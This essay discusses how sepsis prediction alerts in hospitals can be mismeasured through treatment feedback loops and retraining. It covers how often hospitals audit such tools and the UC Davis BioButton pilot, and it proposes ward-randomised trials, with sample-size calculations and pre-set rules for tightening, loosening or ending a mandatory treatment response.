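A successful alert can look inaccurate because treatment prevents the outcome it predicted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and a steroid, blood pressure doesn't fall, and the prediction is counted as an error. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have gone into shock without treatment, and treatment prevents it in 15, the model's positive predictive value appears to drop from 40% to 25%. A hospital that monitors only that number might switch off an alert that was helping to prevent shock.

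Conversely, a model's AUROC can stay the same or rise after launch even though acting on its predictions harms patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their proof covers a simplified case in which everyone got the same treatment before launch and the model's threshold determines treatment afterwards. In sepsis, if a protocol's fluids pushed some flagged patients with weak hearts into organ failure, more of the flagged patients would have the predicted outcome, and the model would seem to have improved.

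Clinicians' responses also end up in the data that developers use to retrain the model. If physicians keep dismissing alerts for leukaemia patients without ordering cultures, some cases of sepsis will never enter the record. A model retrained on that record may underestimate these patients' risk of sepsis and stop flagging them, which leaves physicians with even less reason to test.

BEACON shows how a model's predictions can depend on what physicians do. As the time since a patient's last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned that physicians test the patients they are worried about. Tests were also more common after an alarm, with 74% of patients tested within four hours compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues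 caution that physicians may have noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarm. If alarms do prompt tests, a patient who gets no alarm may go untested, and their predicted risk may fall as time passes.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from patients whose clinicians didn't see its scores. Those patients miss any benefit from the scores. Flagged patients whose clinicians did nothing can't take their place in the data, because the clinicians had reasons for not acting. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that a randomised control group doesn't have that problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites evidence that, if a hospital has to retrain without such a group, using the full history of data works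 better than using only recent data.

### How many hospitals check

*Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in August 2026, reports that 93% of the 5,430 American hospitals surveyed had a standard way to screen patients for sepsis in 2025, but only 42% assessed the use, usability and impact of their sepsis tools, up from 38% a year earlier. That question covers tools such as order sets as well as alerts, so the share of hospitals that audit overrides is probably lower. Hospitals were much more likely to monitor how they manage sepsis, for example by timing antibiotics (79%). Only 31% regularly reported detailed results to unit, nursing and physician leaders.

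Hospitals can't count on vendors to do the checking either. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### Stopping the BioButton

UC Davis Health's pilot of the BioButton, the chest sensor that nurses had questioned before its launch, is a useful example of a hospital deciding to stop using a tool, though the sensor was not a sepsis model. The hospital introduced it in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023, calling it "transformational". Melissa Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led nowhere. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she said that in such a stroke, slurred speech or drowsiness appears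 before the vital signs it tracked change.

The hospital gave no figures when it explained why it dropped the sensor, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. But it was right to run the sensor alongside its existing monitors, because that tested whether the alerts added anything to what staff already had. It was also still calling the project a pilot, which a hospital can end without admitting failure. A sepsis alert should start the same way, with a date on which it stops unless the results justify keeping it.

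### Randomising wards to a mandatory or optional response

Chart reviews can reveal problems with a rule, but they can't show whether a different rule would do better. A comparison of obeyed and overridden alerts can't show this either, because it has the same weakness as the TREWS study. Taj and colleagues add that prompt responses may be more common on better-staffed shifts, where patients would do better anyway.

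A hospital could instead randomly assign its wards to mandatory or optional treatment. Every ward would use the same detector and threshold, and a clinician would have to examine each flagged patient within 30 minutes. On the mandatory wards, staff would then have to take cultures and give a first dose of antibiotics within the hour unless a second clinician approved an exception. On the optional wards, the examining clinician would decide whether to take these steps. Fluids should stay optional on all wards because the case for a fixed rule is weakest there.

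Patients on one ward share staff and habits, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 patients from all over the hospital. The number of patients needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per ward and *ρ* measures how alike they are. Suppose 30% of flagged patients without an infection get antibiotics under the optional rule, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. If it randomised patients individually, it would need about 355 in each group. If it randomised wards instead, with 50 such patients per ward and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45 and the trial would need about 50 wards.

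Few hospitals have that many wards, but each ward can try both rules in random order and be compared with itself. The design effect then becomes 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* − *m* × *η*, where *η* measures how alike a ward's patients are across the two periods. If *η* is 0.04, the design effect falls to 1.45 and 11 wards are enough, though each must run for two periods. These correlations are invented, and a hospital should estimate its own from past records. Arabi and colleagues used a *ρ* of 0.22 when they planned SCREEN, and a value that high would require a much larger trial.

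After a switch, staff who have spent three months under a mandatory rule may keep following it. Excluding data from the first two weeks after each switch would help. The analysis should count every flagged patient under the rule assigned to the ward, whether or not staff followed it, because a rule that staff routinely ignore has failed in practice.

SCREEN had no interim analysis. A trial of compulsory treatment obliges some clinicians to treat patients against their own judgement, so it should have an interim analysis run by people outside the project. The hospital should also promise not to discipline anyone who refuses to give a treatment they believe is dangerous.

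### When to loosen, tighten or end the rule

The hospital should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any, or managers who like the rule will find a reason to keep it.

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Septic patients get antibiotics sooner under the mandatory rule, with few extra needless courses | Tighten: require treatment unless a clinician documents an exception |
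| Septic patients wait just as long, and more people without infections get antibiotics | Loosen: keep the examination and leave treatment to the clinician |
| Most septic patients whose alerts staff overrode had no examination | Tighten the duty to examine and leave treatment optional |
| Most alerts arrive after treatment has begun | Suppress those alerts, or replace the detector |
| The alert finds no more sepsis than staff do without it | End the alert and the rule |

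Mixed results are likely, so the hospital also needs to say how many needless antibiotic courses it would accept for each septic patient treated sooner. Suppose the limit is two, as in the earlier example about thresholds, or five for patients in shock. With 1,000 flagged patients under each rule, the mandatory rule gets antibiotics to 20 more septic patients within the hour and to 90 more people without an infection. That is 4.5 needless courses for each patient treated sooner, which is over the general limit of two. But if 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 90 had low blood pressure, the ratio is 1.5 for them and 9 for everyone else. The hospital could then keep the mandatory rule for patients with low blood pressure and drop it for the rest, provided it had planned that comparison in advance.

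To find out whether the alert is worth having, the trial needs a third group of wards with the alert hidden, as in SCREEN. Those wards would also give the developers data the alert hadn't influenced.
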